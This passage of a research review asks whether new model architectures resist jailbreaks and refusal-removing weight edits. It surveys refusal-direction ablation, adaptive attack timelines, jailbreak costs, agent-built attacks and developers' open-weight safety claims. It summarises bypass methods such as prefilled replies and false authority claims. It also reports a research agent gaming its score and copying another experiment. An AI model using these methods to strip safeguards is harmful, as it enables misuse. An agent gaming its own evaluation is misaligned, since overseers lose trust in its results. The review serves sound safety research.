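| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MoEEdit | 99.3 | 94.1 | 81.0 | 91.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, unedited | 11.8 | 14.7 | 84.5 | 37.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, fine-tuning | 83.4 | 58.4 | 55.7 | 65.8 |
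| GPT-OSS-20B, UnKE | 78.0 | 44.4 | 73.9 | 65.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MoEEdit | 95.9 | 44.1 | 81.1 | 73.7 |

MoEEdit scores 90.8 on Qwen3 by the harmonic mean that Meng and colleagues used, about the same as ROME on the older transformers. On GPT-OSS-20B it scores only 66.0, because the edited model often failed to give the new facts when the prompts were reworded. Fine-tuning did 14 points better there. The tests didn't include ROME, so they don't show how badly it would have done.

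On Qwen3, the older editors usually inserted the new fact, at least for the original wording. Their main failing was that they damaged neighbouring facts, on which UnKE scored 48.2 against 84.5 for the unedited model. That damage matters to someone who wants a precise correction, but would do little to deter an attacker who doesn't mind a few unrelated errors.

MoEEdit kept routing stable. The stability score is the number of experts chosen both before and after editing, divided by the number chosen at either time. For a model that picks eight experts, a score of 78% means that one has changed, and 23% means that five have. MoEEdit scored between 87% and 90%, and the older editors between 16% and 54%. Without the projection, MoEEdit's score fell to about 73%. This drop shows that the projection stabilises routing, but not how much of the older editors' trouble came from unstable routing.

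A later study suggests much of the older approach still works. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues, 2026) adapts MEMIT, a successor to ROME that inserts many facts at once. Two simple adaptations averaged 79.0 and 82.7 on Qwen3, compared with 89.3 for MoEEdit in the same tests. Most of the points they lost were on rephrased questions. On GPT-OSS-20B, all the methods scored within two points of each other.

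Maksimov and colleagues improved on the simple versions by accounting for the similarity between experts in the same layer. Their method, MoTE, averaged 86.4 on Qwen3, and its main calculation took 77 seconds, compared with 477 for MoEEdit. Mixture-of-experts models did obstruct the older editors, but the obstacle was mostly algebra and computing time.

### Is refusal in the same place in every architecture?

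Refusal differs from a fact because many unrelated requests can trigger it. It also seems to have a simpler internal form, the refusal direction that Marbut and colleagues subtracted in their mixture-of-experts tests. An activation is a long list of numbers, so we can picture it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the refusal direction as a line through it.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues demonstrated the direction's effect on 13 chat models, according to Young's (2026) review of earlier work in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* ("abliteration" is a nickname for weight edits that remove refusal). Strengthening the direction made the models refuse, and suppressing it made them comply. The later studies that Young reviews differ on whether one direction is enough. Some found several directions, while others found that a single one accounted for nearly all of the effect.

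The early evidence came from transformers. If refusal depended on attention, existing edits might not reach it in a model without attention. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested this in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* with two transformers (Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), the state-space model Falcon-Mamba, the recurrent model RWKV-6, and Zamba2, a hybrid of Mamba layers and attention.

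One can't compare directions in two models without first aligning them, because the thousandth number in one model's activations has nothing to do with the thousandth in the other's. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore looked for a rotation that lined up the two models' activations on the same prompts. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so it can't stretch one model's activations until they resemble the other's, as a more flexible mapping could.

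They trained a detector of harmful requests on Llama and used the rotation to transfer it to Falcon-Mamba. On the hardest category of requests, which they had kept out of the training data, the transferred detector ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 75% of the time, compared with 78% for a detector trained on Falcon-Mamba itself. When they fitted the rotation to mismatched prompts, the transferred detector's score fell to 33%, which is worse than guessing.

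This is good evidence that the models represent harmful requests similarly, but some of the agreement may come from the fit itself, because a rotation can turn any single direction onto any other and the fit used both harmful and harmless prompts. The result for the held-out category is more convincing than the near-perfect scores on easier tests.

Bosco and Srinivasan also suppressed the transferred refusal direction and measured how often each model complied with harmful requests. As a control, they did the same with a random direction.

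| Model and part tested | Direction from | Unaltered | Refusal direction suppressed | Random direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6 | Llama | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba layers | Llama | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention layers | Llama | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

The evidence is strongest for Falcon-Mamba, where the random direction had no effect and the direction from Llama worked about as well as the model's own (41.5%). On RWKV-6, the random direction produced more than half of the increase, so general disruption may explain much of the effect. In Zamba2, nearly all the effect came from the Mamba layers, so someone who tested only the attention layers, as experience with transformers would suggest, could have wrongly concluded that the hybrid resisted editing.

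RWKV-6 and Zamba2 are each only one example of their type of model, so these results may not hold for others. The experiment also changed activations at run time, not the stored weights. It is therefore evidence about where refusal is located in the models, and only indirectly about how well a permanent edit would work.

The similarity between models can also help defenders. Given only a few labelled examples for a new model, a detector transferred from Llama caught 74.2% of harmful prompts in a new category, compared with 62.8% for one built from those examples alone. Both falsely flagged 5% of harmless prompts.

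*How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, 2026) reports the effects of editing a mixture-of-experts model with 320 billion parameters. The standard edit lowered refusal by 0.066 on a scale from 0 to 1, while an edit covering the whole network lowered it by 0.776. Some categories, including violence and hate, kept measurable refusal throughout.

### Do newer releases keep more of their refusals?

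The developer of a recent editing method has claimed that edits based on a refusal direction increasingly fail on the latest models. Young tested this claim in November 2026 on five pairs of open-weight models. Each pair had an older and a newer release from the same family, and in the four main pairs the releases were 9 to 23 months apart.

Young edited every model with two classes of method. Direction-based edits suppress one or a few refusal directions. The other class, from which Young tested only one method, adjusts the weights towards a goal without assuming that refusal lies along a direction. All the edits had the same nominal search budget and the same limit on how far they could change the start of the model's replies to harmless prompts. A language-model judge then counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts not used in the editing.

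The table shows how much more often the newer model refused than the older one, in percentage points. The direction-based column averages three methods, or four for the small pair.

| Older and newer release | Before editing | After direction-based edits | After the other edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
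| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B (small pair) | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The OLMo pair fits the developer's claim best. The two models refused about equally often before editing, but the newer one refused far more often after direction-based edits. The other edit left the newer model with a refusal rate of only 10.8%, so its extra resistance was specific to direction-based edits. On the newer Qwen model in the first pair, the other edit worked worse than one of the direction-based methods, leaving a refusal rate of 40.4% compared with 14.0%.

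Three of the newer models already refused more than their older counterparts before editing (first column). For the small pair, that initial difference accounts for almost all of the gap after direction-based edits. The newer Mistral model started almost 18 points ahead and had no lead left after editing.

One direction-based edit left Gemma-4-31B's refusal rate at 90.1%, slightly above the unedited model's 89.3%, but the other class of edit reduced it to 0.6%. A tester who tried only the first would have reported almost complete resistance to editing.

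The choice of prompts mattered too. Young compiled 200 prompts about malicious code, and the other 772 came from public test sets. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma model's refusal rate was 49.3 points higher than the older one's on the code prompts but 6.8 points lower on the public ones. The 4.7-point increase in the table is the average across all 972 prompts.

### How much could be chance?

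The editing software searches for good settings partly at random, so two runs on the same model can give different results. Young repeated all ten edits of the small Qwen pair with a different random seed. If $d_i$ is the resulting change in refusal for edit $i$, the standard deviation of a single run is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}$$

The factor of 2 is there because each difference contains the random variation of two runs. With $n = 10$, this gave 9.2 points. In one case, changing only the seed changed refusal by 25.2 points.

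Comparing an older model with a newer one also involves two runs, so the standard deviation of the difference is $9.2 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 13 points. Young counted a difference as clear if it was more than twice that, about 26 points. Five of the 16 differences between individual methods in the four larger pairs exceeded that threshold. The Gemma decrease of 26.0 points exceeded it by about a tenth of a point.

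After the non-directional edit of the small pair, for example, the newer model kept 14.2 points more refusal than the older one with the first seed, but the difference was 0.0 with the second.

Young ran each method only once on the larger models and assumed that their results vary as much as those of the small models. Young also tried assuming that results vary less when refusal is close to 0% or 100% and more in between. In the table's last two columns, only the OLMo increase after direction-based edits was distinguishable from chance under both assumptions, and it would not be if the true variation were at the top of its estimated range.

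### Why release pairs can't isolate architecture

Even if the OLMo increase is real, it isn't evidence that the newer architecture protects the weights, because the two releases also differ in training. The newer OLMo uses a different attention pattern in three quarters of its layers, but its safety training could have changed how it represents refusal. The other pairs are harder to interpret because their models also differ in size. Both newer Qwen models mix ordinary attention with a recurrent alternative, but other things changed between those releases too.

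As with jailbreaks, researchers would need two designs with matched training to isolate the effect of architecture, and they would have to edit both several times. Comparing two safety-training recipes on one architecture would be equally useful. Researchers can't make either comparison with published releases alone, because developers rarely change one thing at a time.

Young examined one architectural feature of the Gemma and OLMo models, which rescale each block's output before adding it to the rest of the computation. Direction-based edits usually assume that this output passes through unchanged, so some of the refusal signal can survive. When Young corrected one such edit for the rescaling, refusal fell in all four models. In Gemma-4-31B, the correction removed about half of the refusal that the original edit had left (19.9 of 40.4 points), but in Olmo-3.1-32B it removed only 7.5 of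 65.0 points.

This is probably the study's clearest case of accidental resistance from architecture. The resistance was only partial, though, and correcting for it lowered Gemma-4-31B's scores on five ability tests by an average of 21.4 points. The feature also can't explain much of the OLMo increase, because the newer OLMo model still kept 57.0 points more refusal than the older one with the corrected edit.

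All these figures overstate how much refusal would survive a more determined editor. Young also tested edited versions that other people had already published. One version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the harmful prompts, compared with 14.0% for Young's most effective edit of the same model. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the published version refused 0.7% and Young's edit 10.8%. Both published versions had average scores on the ability tests within one point of the original model's.

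## How quickly do attackers catch up?

Attackers have taken from a few weeks to about three years to publish an adaptive attack after someone reported that a new design was resistant. The longest delays probably came from lack of interest rather than difficulty. People who set out to jailbreak a language model often need only minutes or hours, and AI agents can now do part of the work.

### Ten cases and their dates

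The intervals below run from the first report of resistance to the first known adaptive attack. They are based on publication dates because papers rarely include the date when work on an attack began. In the two cases marked "designed", the developers intended the resistance.

| Case | Design public | Resistance reported | Adaptive attack | Interval | Share of resistance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
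| Saturated networks (designed) | March 2017 | March 2017 | April 2017 | At most five weeks | 91% to 98% |
| Capsule networks | 2017 | 2018 | 2021 | About three years | 72% |
| Spiking networks | Long before 2019 | 2019 | 2022 | About three years | 36% |
| Vision transformers | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | About a year | Not comparable |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere (designed) | August 2024 | August 2024 | November 2024 | Three months | 72% to 82% |
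| Visual state-space models | January 2024 | March 2024 | Apparently none | 33 months so far | None yet |
| Mixture-of-experts language models | 2023 or earlier | 2024 | December 2025 or earlier | Unclear | 60% |
| Diffusion language models | February 2025 | 2025 | July 2025 | Same paper | 64% to 89% |
| Mamba-2 language model | 2024 | 2026 | 2026 | Same paper | Not comparable |
| Rescaled block outputs (weight edits) | 2024 | 2026 | 2026 | Same paper | 12% to 49% |

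Some of these entries are less reliable than they look. The spiking figure comes from a single adversarially trained network and an attack published in 2023. The 2024 claim for mixture-of-experts models rested on fixed test questions, so it is unclear when anyone first reported that these models resist attacks. The 60% figure is the average for RouteHijack, which came out in 2026.

In the last three rows, one paper reported both the resistance and a way around it, but this doesn't mean that attackers now respond instantly. Researchers who find that old attacks fail have a good reason to delay publishing until they have a new one that works, because the two results together make a stronger paper. The delay from the design's publication was about five months for diffusion language models and well over a year for Mamba-2.

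A claim of resistance can even come after the attack that defeats it. He et al. argued in 2026 that denoising protects diffusion models, but the DIJA attack had been public since 2025, and they included it in their own tests.

### The wait for someone to try

Each interval combines up to three delays: the time before anyone tries an attack, the time it takes to develop one that works, and the time before other people can use it. Capsule networks seem to have lasted three years mainly because of the delay before anyone tried.

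The attacks on capsule networks and saturated networks are similar because both change only how the attacker calculates the gradient, not the model itself. Gu and colleagues had to work out where the gradient was going wrong, but that seems unlikely to explain the difference between five weeks and three years. Nayebi and Ganguli had claimed near-immunity to adversarial examples, which gave other researchers a reason to respond. Few people used capsule networks for anything important, so there was little to gain from breaking them.

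Attackers responded fastest to the two deliberate defences. Incidental robustness may therefore last longer than a deliberate defence of the same strength, because nobody has advertised it.

Academic incentives also delay attacks. According to *AutoAdvExBench*, the benchmark of published image defences, researchers typically don't consider breaking a single defence a contribution. Published attack papers tend to break several at once (eight, nine, ten or thirteen), so a weak defence may go unchallenged until someone has found enough others with the same flaw.

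Even a willing attacker may not get the code to run. The benchmark's creators found 211 suitably varied defence papers with public code, but the vast majority of implementations still didn't work after a few hours of effort, often because they relied on outdated software. The final set had 46 papers. An attacker who can't run a model has to rebuild it, as Brendel and Bethge did, and many probably choose an easier target.

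Slow erosion is thus poor evidence that a design is robust. Erosion may also speed up once the design becomes popular, because attackers then have more to gain from breaking it.

### Why an average would mislead

The published cases can't provide a trustworthy figure for how long incidental robustness lasts on average, because most of them ended in a successful attack. In 2025, *AutoAdvExBench* counted more than thirty peer-reviewed image defences that later work had shown to be ineffective, while its search had found 1,652 papers that possibly described a defence. Some of the rest may be sound, and others may never have faced a serious attack.

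Publication bias can make a new architecture look less or more robust than it is. A researcher who tries to break one and fails has little to publish, so robust designs get less credit than they deserve. If nobody tries, there is also no break to report, and a fragile design can look as if it has survived attacks.

Cases that nobody has broken yet cause a further problem, which statisticians call censoring. We know how long such a design has lasted so far but not how long it will last. Leaving these cases out makes the average too short. If every design had the same constant chance of being broken each month, the usual estimate of the mean survival time would be

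$$\hat{T} = \frac{\text{total months observed, for broken and unbroken designs}}{\text{number of designs broken}}$$

Five cases in the table have a measurable interval between separate papers: roughly 1, 3, 12, 36 and 36 months, an average of about 18 months. The visual state-space models have apparently gone 33 months without an adaptive attack. Assuming that the chance of a break is constant over time, including them raises the estimate to 24 months. With ten unbroken designs of that age instead of one, it would be 84 months. The assumption is unrealistic because interest in a design rises and falls, and nobody knows how many neglected designs to include.

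The same difficulty affects estimates of cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, for four closed models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, so FAR.AI could only estimate that breaking either one would cost at least $14,000. A jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's account of an interview with FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave.

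The $14,000 is a lower limit under one test, so averaging it with the other costs would be meaningless. Gleave also said that FAR.AI had deliberately not run the hardest test. The test it ran used about 1,500 combinations of mostly public jailbreaks and left out attacks that respond to the model's refusals, which usually matter most.

### Working time

FAR.AI has published some of the few direct measurements of an attacker's working time. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every plain request for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. Three attacks then succeeded on 99.6% to 100% of requests.

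One of these attacks exploited the model's trust in users' claims about their own authority, and took about 45 minutes to develop. Another exploited the assumption that the model writes the beginning of its own reply, and took about 150 minutes. The third was a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, which worked unchanged and took about 15 minutes. Those 15 minutes don't include the time it took to develop the original jailbreak.

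Struppek and colleagues attacked DeepSeek's model only through its online service, although the weights were available. Their attacks didn't require advanced technical skill, and the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Every system tested still broke eventually. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

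These differences seem to come mostly from deliberate effort. Davies found that a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$) and credited the gains to investment in safeguards. This gives little reason to expect much incidental robustness, though he didn't compare architectures.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues explicitly set out to learn whether defences break rather than how hard they are to break, and they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences they tested. Against one that adds optimised protective instructions to the prompt, a search trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time and a gradient-based attack 96%.

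They also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants. Human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. Automated attacks aren't necessarily quicker. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG sends about 256,000 queries to the target model to produce one short attack, and skilled people routinely do better by trial and error.

When the defences worked by adding instructions to the prompt, the same types of attack succeeded with them as without them. The original evaluations had therefore missed attacks that weren't especially tailored to the defences. Evaluations of a new architecture could easily miss such attacks too.

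Other recent tests found much smaller gains for attackers. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested whether handmade adaptive attacks could make three commercial tool-using models follow instructions hidden in the material they read. Compared with the best of three stock attacks, the adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 0.4% to 2.1% on GPT-5-mini, from 5.0% to 5.6% on GPT-5.1 and from 0.9% to 3.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *AgentDyn* concludes that attacks currently lag behind defences.

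*AutoDojo* (2026), which generates such attacks automatically, roughly doubled their success rate against a defence called DRIFT on GPT-4o-mini, from 3.6% to 7.7%. Resistance fell only from 96.4% to 92.3%, a relative loss of about 4%. The loss was 19% against a filter called DataFilter. The attacks were relatively ineffective against two other defences, Progent and ROPE.

Nasr and colleagues spent more effort and chose a suitable attack for each defence, which may well explain these results. But the models and defences were mostly different, so some of the newer ones may be harder to break. None of the three papers tested a new architecture, and all of them attacked deliberately built safeguards.

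### Automated attack research

Attackers work faster when they have the model's weights, working code, a similar model that someone has already broken, or earlier attacks to adapt. AI agents can increasingly use these without much human help.

*AutoAdvExBench* measures this on 51 implementations of image defences from real research code and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. In the original version of March 2025, one agent broke 21% of the real defences and another broke 75% of the simplified ones. In the later conference version, Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defences, and a combination of agents broke 37% of the real ones and 87% of the simplified ones.

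These seem to be the latest published scores, and the models are more than a year old. The remaining gap between real and simplified code suggests that attackers spend much of their time understanding other people's software. Agents have probably become better at this since.

Agents can also improve the attack methods themselves. In *Claudini*, first released in March 2026, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues gave agents a library of more than 30 existing white-box attacks, the results of those attacks and a program for scoring new ones. The agents wrote a new attack algorithm, tested it within a fixed computing budget, looked at the result and tried again.

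One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that checks whether messages break a safety policy. The best existing method succeeded against it on 47.5% of 40 requests the agents hadn't seen. Two independent runs of 100 experiments with Claude Opus 4.6 produced methods that succeeded on 75% and 80%. In a conference abstract of the same work, Panfilov and colleagues report success rates of up to 40% for the agents' methods and at most 10% for existing ones. The rates clearly depend on the version of the experiment, but the agents' methods did much better than existing ones in both.

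GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, so this result is relevant to the earlier question of whether routing protects such models. The increase from 47.5% to 80% removed 62% of the model's resistance, about as much as RouteHijack removed from other mixture-of-experts models. The agents did this by improving general-purpose optimisation, apparently without targeting the router. The models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but this result adds to the doubt about how much of RouteHijack's success depended on routing.

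The agents' methods also worked on models they hadn't been developed for. The agents developed their best method on three smaller models, using a task unrelated to safety. It then succeeded every time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist hidden instructions. The best earlier method, after automatic tuning, succeeded 82% of the time. An attacker may therefore be able to do most of the work of developing an attack before a new model comes out, at least if the new model is a transformer like the three smaller ones.

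People still had to watch the agents. After about 95 experiments in one run, the agent started gaming the score, for instance by exceeding the permitted attack length. Its training score improved greatly, but its attacks worked no better on unseen requests. Another agent found a second experiment running on the same machines and copied from it, so the researchers stopped the agent and went back to an earlier point.

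### Could agents break an unfamiliar architecture?

Most of the progress in *Claudini* came from combining and tuning known methods. To see how much the agents depended on them, *Claudini* repeated the experiment with only GCG as a starting point, plus internet access. Without the full library of known methods, Opus 4.6's loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12 and GPT-5.5's rose from 1.06 to 6.03 (lower is better). Opus did better than GPT-5.5 in the restricted test partly because it found another published method online. Even so, its result was worse than the 1.70 that a conventional tuning program got from one of the existing attacks.

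The experiment took away general attack methods, which would still exist when a new architecture appeared. It therefore does not show that agents would be slowed down by a lack of attacks written for that architecture. They might, however, lack a suitable objective. The agents in *Claudini* minimised a loss that somebody had chosen for them, based on making the model produce a particular text. Neyroud and Corley found that a loss of this kind was a poor guide to success on a diffusion language model, so an agent could become very good at minimising it there and still fail to jailbreak the model.

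On the other hand, most of the adaptive attacks in the table were fairly small changes to existing ones. The vote attack on capsule networks reused standard methods, and context nesting came from part of ReNeLLM. An agent that can combine known methods might find changes like these once it or a person has identified the assumption that no longer holds.

A direct test would give agents the full library and a model with an unfamiliar architecture, and let them choose the objective as well as the algorithm. No such experiment seems to have been published. *Claudini* describes its results as a lower bound because the agents had to run a complete attack to try each idea, whereas a human researcher can run smaller checks along the way.

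Knowing about an earlier attack doesn't help if the agent can't apply it. In the original *AutoAdvExBench* tests, giving the agent the paper that had already broken a defence didn't significantly improve its success. The agents in *Claudini* did benefit from earlier work, but they had it as working code with results. If having the code and results made the difference, the first public implementation of an attack on a new architecture could speed up later attacks far more than the first paper does.

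### How fast an attack spreads

Once someone publishes an attack, others may be able to use it almost immediately. The DeepSeek-V3.2 jailbreak had circulated on social media before FAR.AI tried it on V4-Pro, and the same text worked unchanged on many different requests. People can use such an attack just by copying it, so any new release with the same weakness is vulnerable on its first day.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how quickly a new model's safeguards can be bypassed. On 24 October, AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported the model's announcement and Moonshot's statement that it had reduced the model's hacking ability. Sixteen days later, on 9 November, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported that the model complied with 0.3% of plain harmful requests, but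 up to 99.4% when an attacker started its answer with the same short text every time.

The 16 days include testing and writing up, so the attack itself must have taken less time. But Kimi K3.1 Pro isn't an example of a new architecture losing its protection. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model appears to share its base with Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and to differ mainly in later training. The attack also relied on a weakness that FAR.AI had exploited in DeepSeek-V4-Pro six months earlier.

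Modified weights followed just as quickly. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that by 11 November someone was advertising an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 4 November. If it released them that day, the modified version appeared within about a week. However, the advertisement doesn't prove that the modification worked.

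Stokel-Walker also reports that Hugging Face was hosting more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. This is good evidence that weight edits have spread widely since Arditi and colleagues published their work on the refusal direction in 2024. But a total for one month doesn't show how soon each modified version appeared after the original release, how well the edits worked, or how many distinct models people have edited, since many uploads could be variants of the same few.

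Ready-made versions still matter for the last of the three delays. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering modified models to everyone. Someone who downloads a modified model doesn't need to know its architecture or why the first attempts to edit it failed. In early October Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks, but the same uploader still had others on the platform a month later.

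## What do developers now claim when they release open weights?

OpenAI, Thinking Machines Lab and DeepSeek now justify open-weight releases mainly by comparing a model's dangerous abilities with those of models already available. They rely less on refusals, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals. None of the three cites a model's architecture as a reason to think it is safe.

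### Four different claims

A developer can mean at least four things by calling an open-weight model safe:

- a refusal claim, that the model declines harmful requests in the form in which the developer released it;
- a robustness claim, that it still declines them when someone attacks it;
- an incapability claim, that it couldn't give much dangerous help even without safeguards;
- a marginal-risk claim, that it adds little to what people can already do with other models.

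Claims that a model refuses unsafe prompts are the easiest to test and probably the least informative. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 estimated possible harm from the models' refusal rates. Wallace and colleagues object that this tests only the released version, which attackers can change.

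A model can easily pass a refusal test and fail a robustness test, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did when FAR.AI tested it. By then, DeepSeek's own study of its R1 and V3 models, published in *Nature*, had found open-source systems particularly vulnerable to malicious attacks, according to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025).

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) defines marginal risk as the degree to which a model increases risk beyond what is already within reach. Measuring it requires agreement on what would have happened without the release, and that baseline is often hard to establish.

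| Claim | Usual evidence | Does it depend on resistance from architecture? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Refusal rate on plain harmful requests | Probably very little, since refusals come mainly from safety training |
| Robustness | Success rates of jailbreaks, weight edits and fine-tuning | It can, and an adaptive attack may then defeat the claim |
| Incapability | Tests of dangerous skills after removing safeguards | Not directly, but an unfamiliar design can spoil the test |
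| Marginal risk | The same tests on this model and on available ones | Not directly, but the comparison is unfair if one design is harder to test |

The indirect dependence in the last two rows is easy to overlook. A tester has to remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do without them, so the test itself includes an attack. If the attack fails because it doesn't suit the architecture, the model will look less capable than it is.

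### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss is still a good example of how to test an open-weight release. Wallace and colleagues took a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, and tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They then measured how dangerous it had become, not whether it would refuse. They left out AI self-improvement, another risk that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from a worrying level and that fine-tuning was unlikely to change this much.

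The study explicitly assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. Zhang complains that developers often leave their assumptions about the attacker implicit, which makes it hard to tell what a test result covers.

Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss further by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Part of the training rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Refusal rates fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. A claim that gpt-oss is robust against an attacker with these resources would therefore be false, and OpenAI's case for release didn't rely on such a claim.

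The rest of the training aimed to improve the model's skills in biology and cybersecurity. The biology training used specialist material and taught the model to use a web browser better. The cybersecurity training used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player must break into a system to find a hidden string.

The comparison models were three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" danger level in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse.

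| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is seldom written down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
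| Average of outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |

Cybersecurity training made little difference. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. In five simulated networks, all the models scored 0% without hints. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon.

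More attempts would help somewhat. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws could make that many, but one trying to go unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, without advancing the frontier much. This conclusion contributed to its decision to release the model, though it also considered threat models and available safeguards.

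### How strong is that argument?

The comparison with o3 supports an incapability claim. If o3 is below the danger level and the fine-tuned gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, then gpt-oss should be below it too. But there was little room for error, because the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than o3 on one test and matched it on the external ones, and some scores were uncertain by several points. The researchers also acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools basic, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more capability out of the model.

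The comparison with other open-weight models supports a marginal-risk claim. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rival models, so those models could probably do better than their scores suggest. If so, gpt-oss's real contribution is smaller than the measured one, which strengthens the claim.

OpenAI also tried to limit gpt-oss's knowledge by filtering hazardous material out of its training data and roughly halving several biology datasets. After similar training to remove refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets. If halving the data had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse. The researchers take this as a sign that data filtering is not an easy way to limit a model's biology ability, though it might also mean that an attacker wouldn't gain much by training gpt-oss on the removed biology data.

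This argument does not rely on gpt-oss being a mixture-of-experts model. The researchers also did not adapt the fine-tuning to the model's router, whereas RouteHijack and Misrouter later adapted jailbreaks to routers. This omission matters less than it would for an outsider, because the researchers used the same training system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, and a developer already knows how to train its own architecture.

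An outside tester with an unfamiliar model can't count on this. On the long written questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it beat the expert baseline of about 20%. A tester who relied on an older jailbreak that didn't suit the new design would still have seen a score near 0, and might have reported that the model lacked the ability when it had only refused.

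Incapability claims also get harder to make as models improve. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang also cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models are six months to a year behind closed ones. If that is right, the developers of the best open-weight models may already have the same difficulty.

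### Thinking Machines and Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (31 July 2026) explains why the company released the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Neither was among the most capable models at the time. The company therefore asked mainly whether the release would add materially to the risk from existing open-weight models, and concluded that this was unlikely.

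It based the conclusion on three kinds of test. The internal ones covered:

- dangerous knowledge in areas such as biology and hacking, and the ability to put it to use in realistic settings;
- direct requests for harmful content, and misuse of the models as agents with tools;
- harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio.

In all three areas, the two models' results were similar to those of other open-weight models. This reasonably supports a marginal-risk claim but provides little evidence about robustness, since other open-weight models are often easy to jailbreak.

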